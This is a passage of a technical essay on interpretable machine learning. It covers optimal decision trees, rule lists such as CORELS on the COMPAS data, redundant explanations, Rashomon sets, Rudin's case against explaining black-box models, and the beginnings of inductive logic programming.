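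Choosing the test that leaves the fewest errors can miss useful splits. Suppose 20 of 100 patients have flu, and a test separates 50 patients who are all free of it from 50 of whom 20 have it. The best prediction in both groups is "not flu", so the number of errors stays at 20, and a learner that counted only errors would not make the split. Entropy, however, falls by 0.24 bits, because one group now contains only patients without flu and needs no more tests. A feature with a different value for every patient, such as a record number, has the highest possible information gain because it separates the labels perfectly, but it is useless for new patients. C4.5 therefore divides the gain by the entropy of the split itself, which is large when a test produces many small groups.

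A fully grown tree usually fits noise in the training data. CART prunes the tree after growing it, using a penalty α for each leaf. For every subtree, it calculates how much the training error would rise per leaf removed if a single leaf replaced it. For example, if a three-leaf subtree misclassifies 2% of all training cases and a single leaf would misclassify 3%, the rise is 0.01/2 = 0.005 per leaf removed. CART first replaces the subtree with the smallest rise, then recalculates and repeats, which produces a series of ever smaller trees. It uses held-out cases to choose among them. C4.5 instead assumes that each leaf's true error rate is somewhat higher than its training error rate, particularly if the leaf has few cases, and prunes wherever that estimate favours a smaller tree. According to *Decision trees*, researchers have tried many splitting measures and pruning methods without finding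 one that is consistently best.

Many trees together usually predict better than one. A random forest trains each tree on a random resample of the cases, considers only a random subset of tests at each split, and combines the trees' predictions by vote. According to the review, single trees could never match the accuracy of more complex models such as neural networks, but forests can. A person can still follow each tree in a forest, but not hundreds at once.

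### Where greedy splitting fails

Suppose 400 cases have two yes-or-no features, A and B, with 100 cases for each combination of values. The label is A xor B, which is "yes" when exactly one of the two is "yes". A third feature, C, is a poor proxy for the label and agrees with it in 60 of every 100 cases.

Splitting on A produces two groups of 200, each with 100 positive cases. The entropy is still 1 bit, so the gain is zero, and the same is true of B. Splitting on C produces one group with 60% positive cases and one with 40%. The entropy falls to 0.971 bits, a gain of 0.029, so the greedy learner puts C at the root. Within each of these groups, splitting on A or B alone still gives zero gain. A learner that stops when no split has positive gain therefore returns a tree with two leaves and an error of 40%. One that keeps splitting tests A and B under both answers to C and produces a tree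 with eight leaves and no errors. A tree that tests A and then B makes no errors with only four leaves.

Pruning can't repair the eight-leaf tree, because it cuts branches from the bottom and the unnecessary test is at the top. In *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019) describe this as a general problem with CART and C4.5, which may need many more splits to undo a bad one near the root. The eight-leaf tree recovers the labels of the process but not its structure, and a reader would probably take C for the most important feature. Even the best tree doesn't establish whether A or B should come first, because a tree that tests B first is exactly as small and accurate as one that tests A first.

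### Searching for the best tree

The alternative to greed is to define a score for whole trees and search for the tree with the best one. Hu and colleagues minimise

R(*T*) = error(*T*) + λ · leaves(*T*),

where the error is the fraction of training cases that the tree gets wrong and λ is the price of a leaf. With λ = 0.01, an additional leaf is worthwhile only if it corrects more than 1% of the cases. In the xor example, the two-leaf tree on C scores 0.40 + 0.02 = 0.42, the eight-leaf tree 0.08 and the four-leaf tree 0.04.

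Finding the minimum is hard, as it is for point scores. In 1976 Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest proved that building optimal decision trees is NP-hard, and their result covers finding the smallest tree that fits a dataset perfectly. Hu and colleagues calculated that ten yes-or-no features allow 1,000 trees of depth two or less, about five million of depth three or less, and about 10²¹ of depth four or less. But NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and a search doesn't have to examine trees that it can rule out.

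One approach is to give the problem to a general-purpose solver. In 2017, Dimitris Bertsimas and Jack Dunn published an influential version that writes the tree as a mixed-integer program. Its variables represent the feature and threshold each node uses and the leaf each case reaches, and the solver looks for the values that give the fewest errors. Ignatiev, Marques-Silva and colleagues, in *Reasoning-Based Learning of Interpretable ML Models*, report that these trees predicted new cases better than greedy ones, with the largest advantage on small training sets. However, the method could handle only a few thousand cases, and in practice it found provably optimal trees only for the smallest datasets or for shallow trees. A faster successor, BinOCT, searches only complete trees of a fixed depth. This makes the search much easier, since only one of the 429 possible shapes for a binary tree with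 eight leaves is complete, but it can force the tree to include leaves it doesn't need.

Dynamic programming uses the structure of trees more directly. Once the test at a node is fixed, the best subtree for the "yes" cases doesn't depend on the best subtree for the "no" cases, so a program can solve the two problems separately. It can also reuse subtrees it has already found because, for example, the cases with fever and a cough are the same whichever test comes first. DL8, from 2007, worked this way, and later programs ran much faster by adding bounds.

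Hu and colleagues' program, OSDT, shows how bounds work. It tracks the lowest score found so far. For a partly built tree, it takes the errors of the leaves it will not split again and adds λ for every leaf. Any larger tree that keeps those leaves will make at least those errors and have at least one more leaf. If the sum plus λ is no lower than the lowest score so far, the program discards all these larger trees without evaluating them. In the xor example, once it has found the tree that scores 0.04, it can discard every other tree with more than three leaves, since four leaves alone add 0.04 to the score. The best three-leaf tree scores 0.28, so the four-leaf tree is optimal.

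Other bounds follow from λ alone. Merging a split's two leaves into one saves λ and adds errors on at most half the cases that reach the split. In an optimal tree, every split must therefore apply to at least a fraction 2λ of the data, or 20 cases out of 1,000 when λ = 0.01. λ also limits the number of leaves. A single leaf scores at most 0.5 + λ, so with λ = 0.01 a tree with 51 leaves can't do better than a single leaf. OSDT allows a split that reduces the error by no more than λ, but only if the tree splits at least one of the new leaves again. In cases like xor, the search can therefore start with A even though that split doesn't reduce the error at first.

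OSDT was the first practical program to prove that trees of this kind were optimal on datasets of realistic size, though it needs yes-or-no features. Its successor GOSDT, from *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2020), accepts other measures of error. If a user stops it early, it reports how far the current tree could be from the best score. It works best with a small or medium number of features. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) speeds up GOSDT with guesses from a boosted ensemble of 40 one-split trees. On two datasets, one on criminal reoffending and one on credit risk, the faster version had about the same test accuracy as a commercial program based on Bertsimas and Dunn's work and reached it sooner.

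Exact search can find a smaller and more accurate tree. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) shows two trees for a test problem called Monk 2, a CART tree with 16 leaves and 69% accuracy and a GOSDT tree with nine leaves and 73% accuracy. The label in Monk 2 is "yes" if exactly two of six features have their first value. This rule is short to state, but a tree of yes-or-no tests needs 41 leaves to compute it exactly. The nine-leaf tree is provably optimal only among trees, and only for a score that trades off errors against leaves. It does not show that the labels were generated by counting features.

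### Rule lists

A rule list is a series of if-then rules in a fixed order, with a default prediction at the end. The first rule whose condition holds decides the label. Every rule list is a decision tree in which each test has a leaf on at least one side, and every decision tree can be rewritten as a rule list. Lists are often easier to print and discuss, but each rule's meaning depends on the rules before it, because it applies only to cases that none of them matched.

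Rivest introduced decision lists in 1987 and showed that a greedy algorithm will find one that fits the data perfectly if such a list exists with at most *k* conditions per rule. The algorithm looks for a rule with at most *k* conditions whose matching cases all have the same label, adds it to the list, removes those cases and repeats. It can't get stuck, because if a rule's matching cases all have the same label, removing some of them doesn't change that. For the xor data with *k* = 2, it might find "if A and B, then no", then "else if A, then yes", "else if B, then yes" and "else no". The guarantee fails when labels are noisy, since there may be no rule whose matching cases all have the same label.

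RIPPER, which William Cohen published in 1995, is a greedy method for learning rules from noisy data. It sets aside about a third of the cases for pruning. It grows a rule on the rest by adding one condition at a time until the rule covers no negative cases, then deletes conditions from the end as long as this improves the rule on the pruning cases. It removes the cases that the rule covers and starts on the next rule. When further rules no longer improve the fit enough to justify their length, it goes back and tries to replace or revise each rule. Cohen's later SLIPPER gives each rule a weight and sums the weights of the rules that cover a case.

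Bayesian rule lists, introduced by Benjamin Letham and colleagues in 2015, use a random search instead. The method first collects conditions that occur often in the data. It then combines a prior probability, which favours short lists with few conditions per rule, with a measure of how well each list explains the labels. The search adds, removes or swaps rules, and spends most of its time on the more probable lists. Each rule gives a probability, not just a label. Letham and colleagues used the method to predict stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, and found the resulting list more accurate than the CHADS₂ point score.

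CORELS can show how close its rule list is to the best one, which neither RIPPER nor a random search can do. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*. It minimises the training error plus λ for each rule, using bounds that Hu and colleagues later adapted for trees. The search is easier for lists than for trees. With ten features and at most two conditions per rule, there are about eight million lists of up to four rules, far fewer than the 10²¹ trees. Among lists that contain the same rules in different orders, CORELS continues only with the most accurate. On the datasets in the study, it generally found the best list within seconds and proved it optimal within about ten minutes.

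The best-known result concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its formula is secret. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and reported that the scores were biased against Black defendants. From these records, CORELS learned to predict reoffending within two years with three rules:

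1. Predict yes for men aged 18 to 20.
2. Otherwise, predict yes for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences.
3. Otherwise, predict yes for anyone with more than three prior offences.

The list predicts "no" for everyone else. It was right for 66.5% of held-out defendants, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS. Angelino and colleagues conclude that reaching this accuracy did not require a secret formula. Unlike a good list built greedily, this one comes with a proof that, at the chosen λ, no other list built from the same candidate rules has a better score on the training data.

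Two classifiers can be equally accurate and disagree about many people, so COMPAS may not work like the list. The list also doesn't explain why people reoffend. It predicts that a 19-year-old woman with three prior offences won't reoffend, but that a 22-year-old woman with the same record will. This difference is implausible as a fact about women and probably reflects the penalty on extra rules and a shortage of such cases. The label also comes from records of new arrests, so the process that generates it includes police behaviour. Angelino and colleagues say that their models only predict and are unsuitable for making policy, since they are not causal and don't account for some mistakes being worse than others.

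In a falling rule list, each rule gives a probability, and the probabilities decrease from top to bottom, so a clinician can identify the patients at highest risk after checking only a few conditions. *Falling Trees* (Babbar, Boner et al., 2026) extends this idea to trees. In a falling tree, whenever a test has a leaf on one side and further tests on the other, the leaf's risk must be at least as high as that of every leaf below those tests. The heart attack tree is not a falling tree, because its low-risk leaf for younger patients comes before a high-risk leaf for older ones.

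Babbar and colleagues' program, GRAVITree, minimises the error plus a penalty μ for each test that has further tests on both sides, so a large μ produces lists and a small one allows more branching. The program returns every falling tree whose score is close to the best, so that experts can choose among them. Trees with a small μ had a lower average test error than falling rule lists on 18 of 21 datasets, the same error on one and a higher error on two, though some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The lists usually needed fewer tests to classify positive cases.

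Falling trees had more mixed results against ordinary sparse trees. On a heart disease dataset, they made slightly more errors overall (22.3% against 20.3%), but they missed fewer of the positive cases (19.8% against 23.7%) and needed fewer tests on average to classify one (2.7 against 3.3). On the COMPAS, credit risk and income datasets, the falling trees needed more tests for positive cases than the ordinary trees did, so the constraint doesn't always reduce the number of tests for urgent cases.

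### Redundant conditions

People often explain a tree's prediction by the path the case followed. In the heart attack tree, the explanation for an older patient with a fast heartbeat would be "blood pressure above 91, age over 62.5, sinus tachycardia". The first condition is redundant because the tree would also have predicted high risk if the patient's blood pressure had been lower. A reader who doesn't notice this could conclude that adequate blood pressure contributes to the patient's risk.

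Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, define a path as redundant if some of its conditions already guarantee the prediction, whatever the values of the other features. They prove that even the smallest possible tree can have very redundant paths. Suppose a disease is present if any of *m* tests is positive. A tree has to check the tests one after another, so its longest path to a positive diagnosis contains *m* − 1 negative results followed by a positive one, although the positive result is enough by itself. Reordering the tests doesn't remove this redundancy, because some test must come last.

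Redundant paths are common in practice. Izza and colleagues trained trees on 67 public datasets with two programs. On average, 32.1% of paths were redundant in trees from Interpretable AI, the commercial program based on Bertsimas and Dunn's work, and 46.9% in trees from an older greedy learner called ITI. All 24 example trees they checked from textbooks, surveys and research papers had at least one redundant path. Published optimal trees from OSDT and GOSDT were no better, with between 55% and 75% of paths redundant, including three of the five paths in a tree for the COMPAS data. Minimising the number of leaves makes the whole tree small, but it doesn't make each path as short as an explanation could be.

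Rule lists have a similar problem. Explaining why the fifth rule applied requires saying why the first four didn't, and some of those reasons may be unnecessary. *No silver bullet* (2023) measured this by building explanations as a careful reader might, from the conditions of the rule that applied and one failed condition from each earlier rule that would have given a different label. For lists from CN2, a greedy learner from the 1980s, about half the conditions in an average explanation were unnecessary on the worst dataset. For trees from Interpretable AI, the figure was about 60%. In a published tree for diagnosing coronary artery disease, at least ten of the 19 conditions on one path were redundant.

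The same paper proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether any change to a case's features would change a rule list's prediction. For trees, a program can decide this quickly. The NP-completeness result again concerns the worst cases, and short lists are often easy. For example, all three rules in the COMPAS list predict "yes", so their order doesn't matter, and "more than three prior offences" is a complete explanation for anyone it fits.

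Redundant conditions take a clinician who only needs the prediction a little longer to read, but they are true of the case and don't change the prediction. They can also be removed quickly. Izza and colleagues' program took an average of 0.06 seconds for each of the Interpretable AI trees. Redundancy is a bigger problem for someone who reads the tree to learn about the disease, because the path doesn't show which conditions produce the prediction and which are there only because the tree had to test them first. Even the shortened explanation shows only which features are enough to fix the tree's output, and the tree may be wrong about the patient.

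### Tables, trees and rules in use

The argument about redundancy assumes that shorter explanations are easier to understand. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), Jan Huysmans and colleagues tested how well people use decision tables, binary trees, ordinary if-then rules and oblique rules, whose conditions are weighted sums of features. A decision table sets out combinations of conditions in a grid, with the prediction for each. Participants solved problems with the models, and the researchers recorded their accuracy, response time and confidence. Tables did significantly better than the other formats on all three measures, and participants also voted them the easiest to use.

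This result counts against measuring readability by the number of conditions, since a table often repeats conditions that a rule would leave out. One possible reason for it is that a table keeps every feature in the same place, so the reader can look up a case without working out which earlier tests or rules it has passed. For the xor data, a two-by-two table shows the whole pattern at a glance, while a tree spreads it over four paths. But ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, so the advantage may not extend to larger models. The tasks tested whether people could work with a model, which is close to what Lipton calls simulatability, but not whether they correctly understood the process that produced the data.

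## When many classifiers fit equally well

GOSDT and CORELS can prove that no model in their hypothesis language scores better on the training data, but the proof doesn't show how many others come close, and often many do. The statistician Leo Breiman, one of the developers of CART, named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after an Akira Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. His example was a linear regression that uses the best five of 30 candidate variables, which leaves 142,506 combinations to choose from. Many of the resulting equations may have a squared error within 1% of the lowest, although they contain different variables and suggest different explanations. Similarly, when Breiman removed a random 2–3% of the training cases, a tree learner could return a quite different tree with almost the same test error.

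The Rashomon set consists of all the models in a hypothesis language whose score is within a set margin of the best. Let *F* be the language, *L*(*f*) the score of a model *f* (lower is better) and *f*\* the best model. With an additive margin ε, the set is

{ *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + ε },

and with a multiplicative margin it is

{ *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ (1 + ε) · *L*(*f*\*) }.

Suppose the best tree scores 0.20 and ε is 0.03. The additive set contains every tree that scores up to 0.23, so a tree of the same size as the best one may make 30 more errors in 1,000 cases. The multiplicative set contains only trees that score up to 0.206, which allows six more errors. In the earlier xor example, the two best trees both score 0.04 and differ only in whether they test A or B first. A multiplicative margin of 5% includes only those two. An additive margin of 0.05 also includes the eight-leaf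 tree that starts with the unnecessary feature C, since it scores 0.08.

### Listing every good tree

These sets can contain more than 10¹² trees, even with only ten features and a maximum depth of four, according to Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*. In 2022, Rui Xin and colleagues published TreeFARMS, the first program to list the whole set for sparse trees. It adapts the search for a single optimal tree, but discards a partly built tree only if no completion can come within the margin. It also saves work by storing the good subtrees for each group of cases. Any "yes" subtree and "no" subtree whose scores add up to no more than the limit then form a member of the set.

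TreeFARMS needs the margin in advance, and it returns the trees in no particular order. A margin that is too wide can produce billions of trees, and a user who stops the program early may not have the best ones. SORTeD, by Arslan and colleagues, lists trees from best to worst, so a user can ask for the first thousand. It starts by finding the optimal tree, then keeps a sorted list of subtrees for each side of each split. Suppose the two best subtrees on the left score 0.10 and 0.40, and the two best on the right score 0.10 and 0.32. The best combination scores 0.20. The next is either 0.10 + 0.32 = 0.42 or 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50, so the program returns the tree that scores 0.42 and keeps the other in a queue. On 30 standard datasets, SORTeD was up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS and used up to ten times less memory.

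PRAXIS, which Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, introduced, gives up the guarantee of finding every tree. For each possible split, a fast method builds one good subtree on each side. If the scores of these two subtrees add up to more than the limit, PRAXIS drops the split. This can lose good trees when the fast method does badly, so whenever the program finds a better subtree on one side, it raises the limit on the other side and searches there again. Heile and colleagues compared the three programs on trees of depth five or less, with a multiplicative margin of 3%:

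| Dataset | Cases | Yes-or-no features | TreeFARMS | SORTeD | PRAXIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 65 s, 3.7 GB | 7 s, 0.2 GB | 0.1 s, 0.1 GB |
| Diabetes | 253,680 | 33 | 553 s, 28 GB | 683 s, 1.1 GB | 0.8 s, 0.3 GB |
| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | did not finish | 34 hours, 22 GB | 35 s, 0.3 GB |
| Higgs | 11,000,000 | 84 | did not finish | did not finish | 40 min, 22 GB |

A program "did not finish" if it needed more than 90 hours or 200 GB. On the diabetes data, SORTeD used far less memory than TreeFARMS but was slower, so its speed advantage doesn't hold for every dataset.

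Every tree that PRAXIS returns is within the limit. Where an exact program also finished, PRAXIS found at least 98% of the set on average for every dataset, and usually all of it. Nobody can check its coverage this way on data like Higgs, where the exact programs fail. PRAXIS's running time and memory use grow with the number of trees it finds. On one dataset with 451 features it needed 29 GB, slightly more than an older approximate method.

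With such a list, a user can look for a tree with properties that are hard to build into the original search. Arslan and colleagues, for example, took the ten million most accurate trees for a dataset and looked for those that also had similar true positive rates for two groups of people.

### Why a simple model may be in the set

The size of Rashomon sets could explain why simple models often do well. Rudin (2018) argues informally in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that finite data usually leave many accurate models that make different predictions. If this set is large and varied enough, it probably includes some models that a simpler model can approximate well, so the simpler model is accurate too. Rudin explicitly does not assume that nature is simple.

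Lesia Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr formalized the argument in 2022 using the Rashomon ratio, the share of all models in a language that belong to the Rashomon set. If the ratio is *r* and *m* simple models are like random draws from the larger language, the probability that none of them is in the set is (1 − *r*)^*m*. If one model in 1,000 is in the set and there are 5,000 simple models, this probability is below 1%.

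Both assumptions are doubtful. Simple models are not random draws, because they share a form that may or may not suit the problem. The ratio can also be tiny. Heile and colleagues cite a finding from the 2022 work that even large Rashomon sets, with an additive margin of 5%, made up only about 10⁻³⁹ of the hypothesis space. Finding one good model would then take about 10³⁹ random draws on average.

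A second version of the argument relies on closeness rather than chance. If every complex model has a simple one that disagrees with it on at most 2% of cases, the best simple model can make at most two percentage points more errors than the best complex one. The doubtful assumption here is that such a simple model exists. Suppose there are ten independent yes-or-no features, each evenly split, and the label is "yes" when an odd number of them are "yes". A decision tree that tests at most nine features on each path does no better than a coin toss, because an untested feature can always reverse the answer. A tree that gets every label right needs 1,024 leaves. A program that counts the "yes" features would take one line, so whether a simple model exists depends on the language used to write the model.

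Noise in the labels makes the argument more plausible. If a fraction *q* of labels is flipped at random, a model that would be wrong in a fraction *e* of cases on clean labels has an error of

*q* + (1 − 2*q*) · *e*.

Suppose a complex model matches the process exactly and a simple one is wrong 10% of the time. On clean labels, their error rates differ by ten percentage points. If 30% of labels are flipped, their error rates are 30% and 34%, so an additive margin of five percentage points admits both to the set of good models. Semenova, Rudin and colleagues later described an indirect effect of noise. Complex models generalise badly from noisy data, so analysts choose simpler languages, in which a larger share of models is usually good. Nguyen, McTavish and colleagues (2026) note in *REALITrees* that noise also increases the average disagreement between members of the set.

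This makes it easier to find a readable predictor but harder to recover the process. In the example, noise narrows the gap in score, but the simple model is still wrong about the process in one case out of ten.

### The argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that people making high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail or medical treatment, should use interpretable classifiers instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. An explanation that agrees with the opaque classifier in 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and a user may not know which those are. If the explanation agreed in every case, it could replace the classifier.

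An explanation that matches a model's predictions on almost every input may still use different features. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, found that it depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so the linear model could have depended on race even if the COMPAS formula doesn't include it. Other explanations leave out too much. A saliency map for an image of a husky may highlight the same edges whether the label is "husky" or "flute".

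Some of Rudin's objections concern how people use the models. COMPAS doesn't account for how serious the current offence is, and a judge who doesn't know this can't correct for it. It also requires more than 130 inputs. If a clerk has an independent 1% chance of mistyping each one, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake. According to its documentation, COMPAS would be readable if the company published the formula, so opacity doesn't always come from complexity.

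Rudin calls the general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth for data with meaningful features. The argument would be weaker if readable models were much less accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models and then correcting the data improved the predictions much more. Rudin had not yet found a high-stakes problem that required a black box, and proposed that regulators forbid black boxes wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would require companies that sell a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

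Rudin acknowledges that readable models can take more computation and expertise to build, and that it is harder for companies to profit from a formula anyone can copy. The proposed ban applies only where a readable model is equally accurate, but the objection to unfaithful explanations applies regardless of relative accuracy.

### What readability costs in accuracy

Evidence for Rudin's view dates back to at least 2006, when the statistician David Hand showed that simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets, as *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recounts. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven widely used methods on 20 tabular datasets. After 68,500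 runs, they concluded that there was no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. A readable model can therefore match an opaque one, though not necessarily on every dataset.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) used far more data but compared readable methods only with one another. On 79 tables with two classes, explainable boosting machines had a slight lead and naive Bayes, which treats features as independent within each class, did worst. The other methods' results overlapped too much to rank them. Properties such as table size and class balance did not reliably predict which method would do best, so an analyst has to try several. GOSDT produced much smaller trees than a greedy learner, but its predictions were slightly worse and it took about 100 times as long to train.

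A direct comparison with a strong opaque model comes from Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin (2026), in *TT-SPARSE*. Their method trains a network of nodes that each take a few yes-or-no inputs and return yes or no. After training, a program lists a node's answer to every combination of its inputs and condenses the list into a short formula of "and", "or" and "not". The final prediction is a weighted sum of these formulas and single features. The opaque model is TabM, a deep network for tables. Here are some of the results, with AUC on held-out data:

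| Dataset | TT-SPARSE | Conditions in its rules | TabM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.931 | 11 | 0.924 |
| COMPAS | 0.730 | 9 | 0.731 |
| Credit card default | 0.792 | 128 | 0.788 |
| Bank marketing | 0.910 | 112 | 0.935 |
| Road safety | 0.776 | 236 | 0.885 |
| Forest cover | 0.855 | 194 | 0.980 |

TT-SPARSE had the higher AUC on five of the 14 two-class datasets, though some of the differences were smaller than the uncertainty in the figures. The models that tie aren't always readable. Soegeng and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that people can't understand a set of rules with more than 50 conditions, and the rules for credit card default have 128. All three researchers work for a company that sells the method, so they had an interest in a good result, which makes the large gaps on some datasets more convincing.

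The pattern fits the argument about noise. Nobody can predict reoffending well from the COMPAS records, and a model with nine conditions does as well as a deep network. In another dataset, of endgame positions from a board game, the game's rules determine the outcome, and TabM reached 0.997 while TT-SPARSE reached only 0.892. The columns in the board-game dataset also have clear meanings, so meaningful features alone don't make a simple model competitive.

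TabM learns each table from scratch and may not be the strongest opaque competitor. Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN are trained in advance on very many artificial datasets. They can then predict labels for a new table from its labelled cases without further training. *OmniTabBench* (2026) compares eight leading or near-leading models, including TabPFN, on 1,815 datasets. Neither Soegeng and colleagues nor Billa and colleagues tested a tabular foundation model, so their results can't show how much less accurate a readable classifier is than the best available one.

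For images, the comparison changes because the columns are pixels. A rule about pixel 4,017 means nothing to a reader, and the same bird can occupy different pixels in each photograph. Rudin describes a network that matches parts of an image to similar parts of training images, such as the head of a particular sparrow, and adds up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the networks it was based on. A reader can follow the final sum, but a deep network still computes the similarities, so this is not an interpretable classifier in the sense used here. For text, individual words make readable columns, but a weighted sum of word counts ignores word order, so it gives "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" the same score.

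### What one readable model is evidence for

Rudin's objection to ProPublica's analysis also applies to treating a readable classifier as a description of how the world works. A classifier's predictions can match the outcomes of a disease process without using the variables involved in that process.

Models that fit about equally well can disagree. One of the two breast lesion cards from FasterRisk uses oval shape and the other doesn't, though their AUCs differ by less than 0.01. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) found that different algorithms for fitting additive models led to different insights into the same data. Predictions for individuals can differ too, since two classifiers that each mislabel 10% of cases may disagree on up to 20% of them. If an analyst publishes one readable model, its choice of variables may therefore depend more on the algorithm or the sample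 than on the process that generated the data. More data will remove only some of this ambiguity.

In 2019, Aaron Fisher, Rudin and Francesca Dominici proposed reporting a variable's importance across the whole Rashomon set. They define a model's reliance on a variable as its error after shuffling that variable's values, divided by its error before. They call the range from the lowest to the highest reliance among all models in the set model class reliance.

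Suppose a clinic records fever twice, once from a thermometer and once from a nurse's note, and the two always agree. Half the patients have a fever, and fever gives the right label 90% of the time. A model that uses only the thermometer has an error of 10%. Shuffling the thermometer column raises the error to 50%, five times as high, so the model's reliance on the thermometer is 5. A model that uses only the note is equally accurate, but its reliance on the thermometer is 1, since shuffling that column changes nothing. Across these equally accurate models, reliance on the thermometer therefore ranges from 1 to 5, as does reliance on the note. An analyst who saw only the first model would conclude that the thermometer was essential and the note irrelevant.

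A lower end well above 1 is more informative, because it means that every good model in the language relies on the variable. A lower end of 1 means only that some good model does not need it. In the example, every good model needs at least one of the two records of fever, but the analyst will discover this only by shuffling the two columns together.

The range can also change if the sample changes. The Rashomon importance distribution, which Jon Donnelly and colleagues introduced in 2023, accounts for this by resampling the data many times and finding the Rashomon set for each resample. For any importance value *k*, it reports

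the average over resamples of (models in the set with importance ≤ *k*) / (all models in the set).

The result is a full distribution of importance for each variable, and one unusual sample or model has little effect on it. However, every model has equal weight, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that weighting trees equally can let slight variants of one idea dominate. In the xor example, the tree that starts with A and the one that starts with B count as two models, although they give the same answer in every case.

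Analysts may not need the whole set of well-fitting trees to learn which features matter most for prediction. A single optimal tree is a fair guide to those features, though a poor guide to their order. Arslan and colleagues measured a feature's importance by how much the scores of the best trees worsened when they removed it and searched again. They used the best 10,000 trees as a reference and repeated the test on 20 resamples of each of 29 datasets. The single best tree identified nearly the same top five features as the reference on 19 datasets, and the best 100 trees did so on 26. For the ranking of all features, the single best tree came close to the reference on only five datasets, and the best 100 trees on 17.

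Agreement among models that fit equally well is stronger evidence than a single model, but only about prediction. In the earlier example of two sensors, one sensor records only noise, yet every linear model that predicts the label almost perfectly needs it. This suppressor variable therefore appears important in all of those models.

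## Learning logical rules about objects and relations

The sums, trees and lists described so far take their input from a table with one row per case and the same columns for every case. Some cases don't fit that form. A puzzle that goes back to *Inductive Inference of VL Decision Rules* (Michalski and Larson, 1977) uses ten drawings of trains, five heading east and five heading west. Each train pulls a few cars, and each car has a length, a shape, a load and perhaps a roof. The task is to find a rule that tells the two groups apart. One rule that works is that a train is eastbound if it has a short, closed car.

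A table with fixed columns can't express this rule directly. If the columns are "first car short", "first car closed", "second car short" and so on, the rule needs a separate part for each position. Trains of up to four cars require four parts, and the learner can find each one only from trains that have a short closed car in that position. The resulting rule doesn't apply to a fifth car. Two summary columns, "has a short car" and "has a closed car", don't show whether the same car is both short and closed, since a train with a short open car and a long closed one gets a "yes" in both. A column for "has a short closed car" would solve the problem, but the person adding it would already have found the rule.

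First-order rules avoid the difficulty by using variables that stand for objects:

```
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), short(C), closed(C).
```

The sign ":-" means "if" and the commas mean "and", so train T is eastbound if it has some car C that is both short and closed. Predicates, such as "short" and "has_car", are properties or relations that are true or false of objects. A rule can mention several objects. In an example from *Logical reduction of metarules* (2019), a train belongs to the class if it has one long car with two wheels and another with three.

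In 1994 Michie and colleagues ran a competition based on the trains for readers of a British computing weekly. The announcement, which Srinivasan (1994) circulated, compared the task to scientific discovery, in which people conjecture a law and then test it on fresh observations. *On the Rails* reports that the short-closed-car rule correctly classified all five new westbound trains but misclassified two of the new eastbound ones. Four readers accounted for those two by adding "or exactly four cars and a circular load". The longer rule fits all 20 trains, but only two of them support the addition.

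### The formal problem

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is the branch of machine learning that learns sets of such rules, called logic programs. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, define an ILP problem by three sets. The background knowledge B contains facts and rules that the learner takes as true, such as has_car(train1, car3) and short(car3). The set E⁺ contains positive examples, such as eastbound(train1), and E⁻ contains negative ones, such as eastbound(train7). In the strict version of the problem, the learner looks for a set of rules H, the hypothesis, such that

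B ∪ H ⊨ e for every e in E⁺, and
B ∪ H ⊭ e for every e in E⁻,

where ⊨ means "entails". Together with the background knowledge, then, the rules must imply every positive example and no negative one. Most systems also treat whatever they can't derive as false, so B doesn't have to list the cars that aren't short.

The background knowledge B serves the same purpose as the features in a table, but it can contain rules as well as facts. For example, one line of code can define addition for all whole numbers. Cropper and Dumančić point out that a table would need *n*³ columns to represent the sums of just the first *n* numbers, which is a million columns for *n* = 100.

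A hypothesis that only lists the positive examples satisfies the definition but is useless for new trains. Learners therefore restrict the hypothesis language, for example by limiting the number of variables in a rule, and many prefer short programs. These restrictions and B already supply much of what the final program contains, which is why ILP can sometimes learn from a single example.

Relations also let a rule compare cases. In a 1992 project on drug design, Ross King and colleagues gave an ILP system pairs of drugs in which the first was more active, plus facts about their chemical structure. One of its rules predicts that drug A is more active than drug B if, among other conditions, B has no substitutions at positions 4 and 5 and A is less flexible than B at position 3. A chemist can test a rule like that by making new compounds. King's later Robot Scientist used ILP to form hypotheses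 about yeast genes, then devised and ran experiments to test them. Such experiments provide better evidence about a process than a good fit to existing data does.

### One search, step by step

*Learning programs by learning from failures* (Cropper and Morel, 2020) introduces Popper, a system named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science progresses by refuting hypotheses. The system repeatedly generates a candidate program with a constraint solver, tests it on the examples using the logic programming language Prolog, and turns any failure into a constraint that rules out other candidates.

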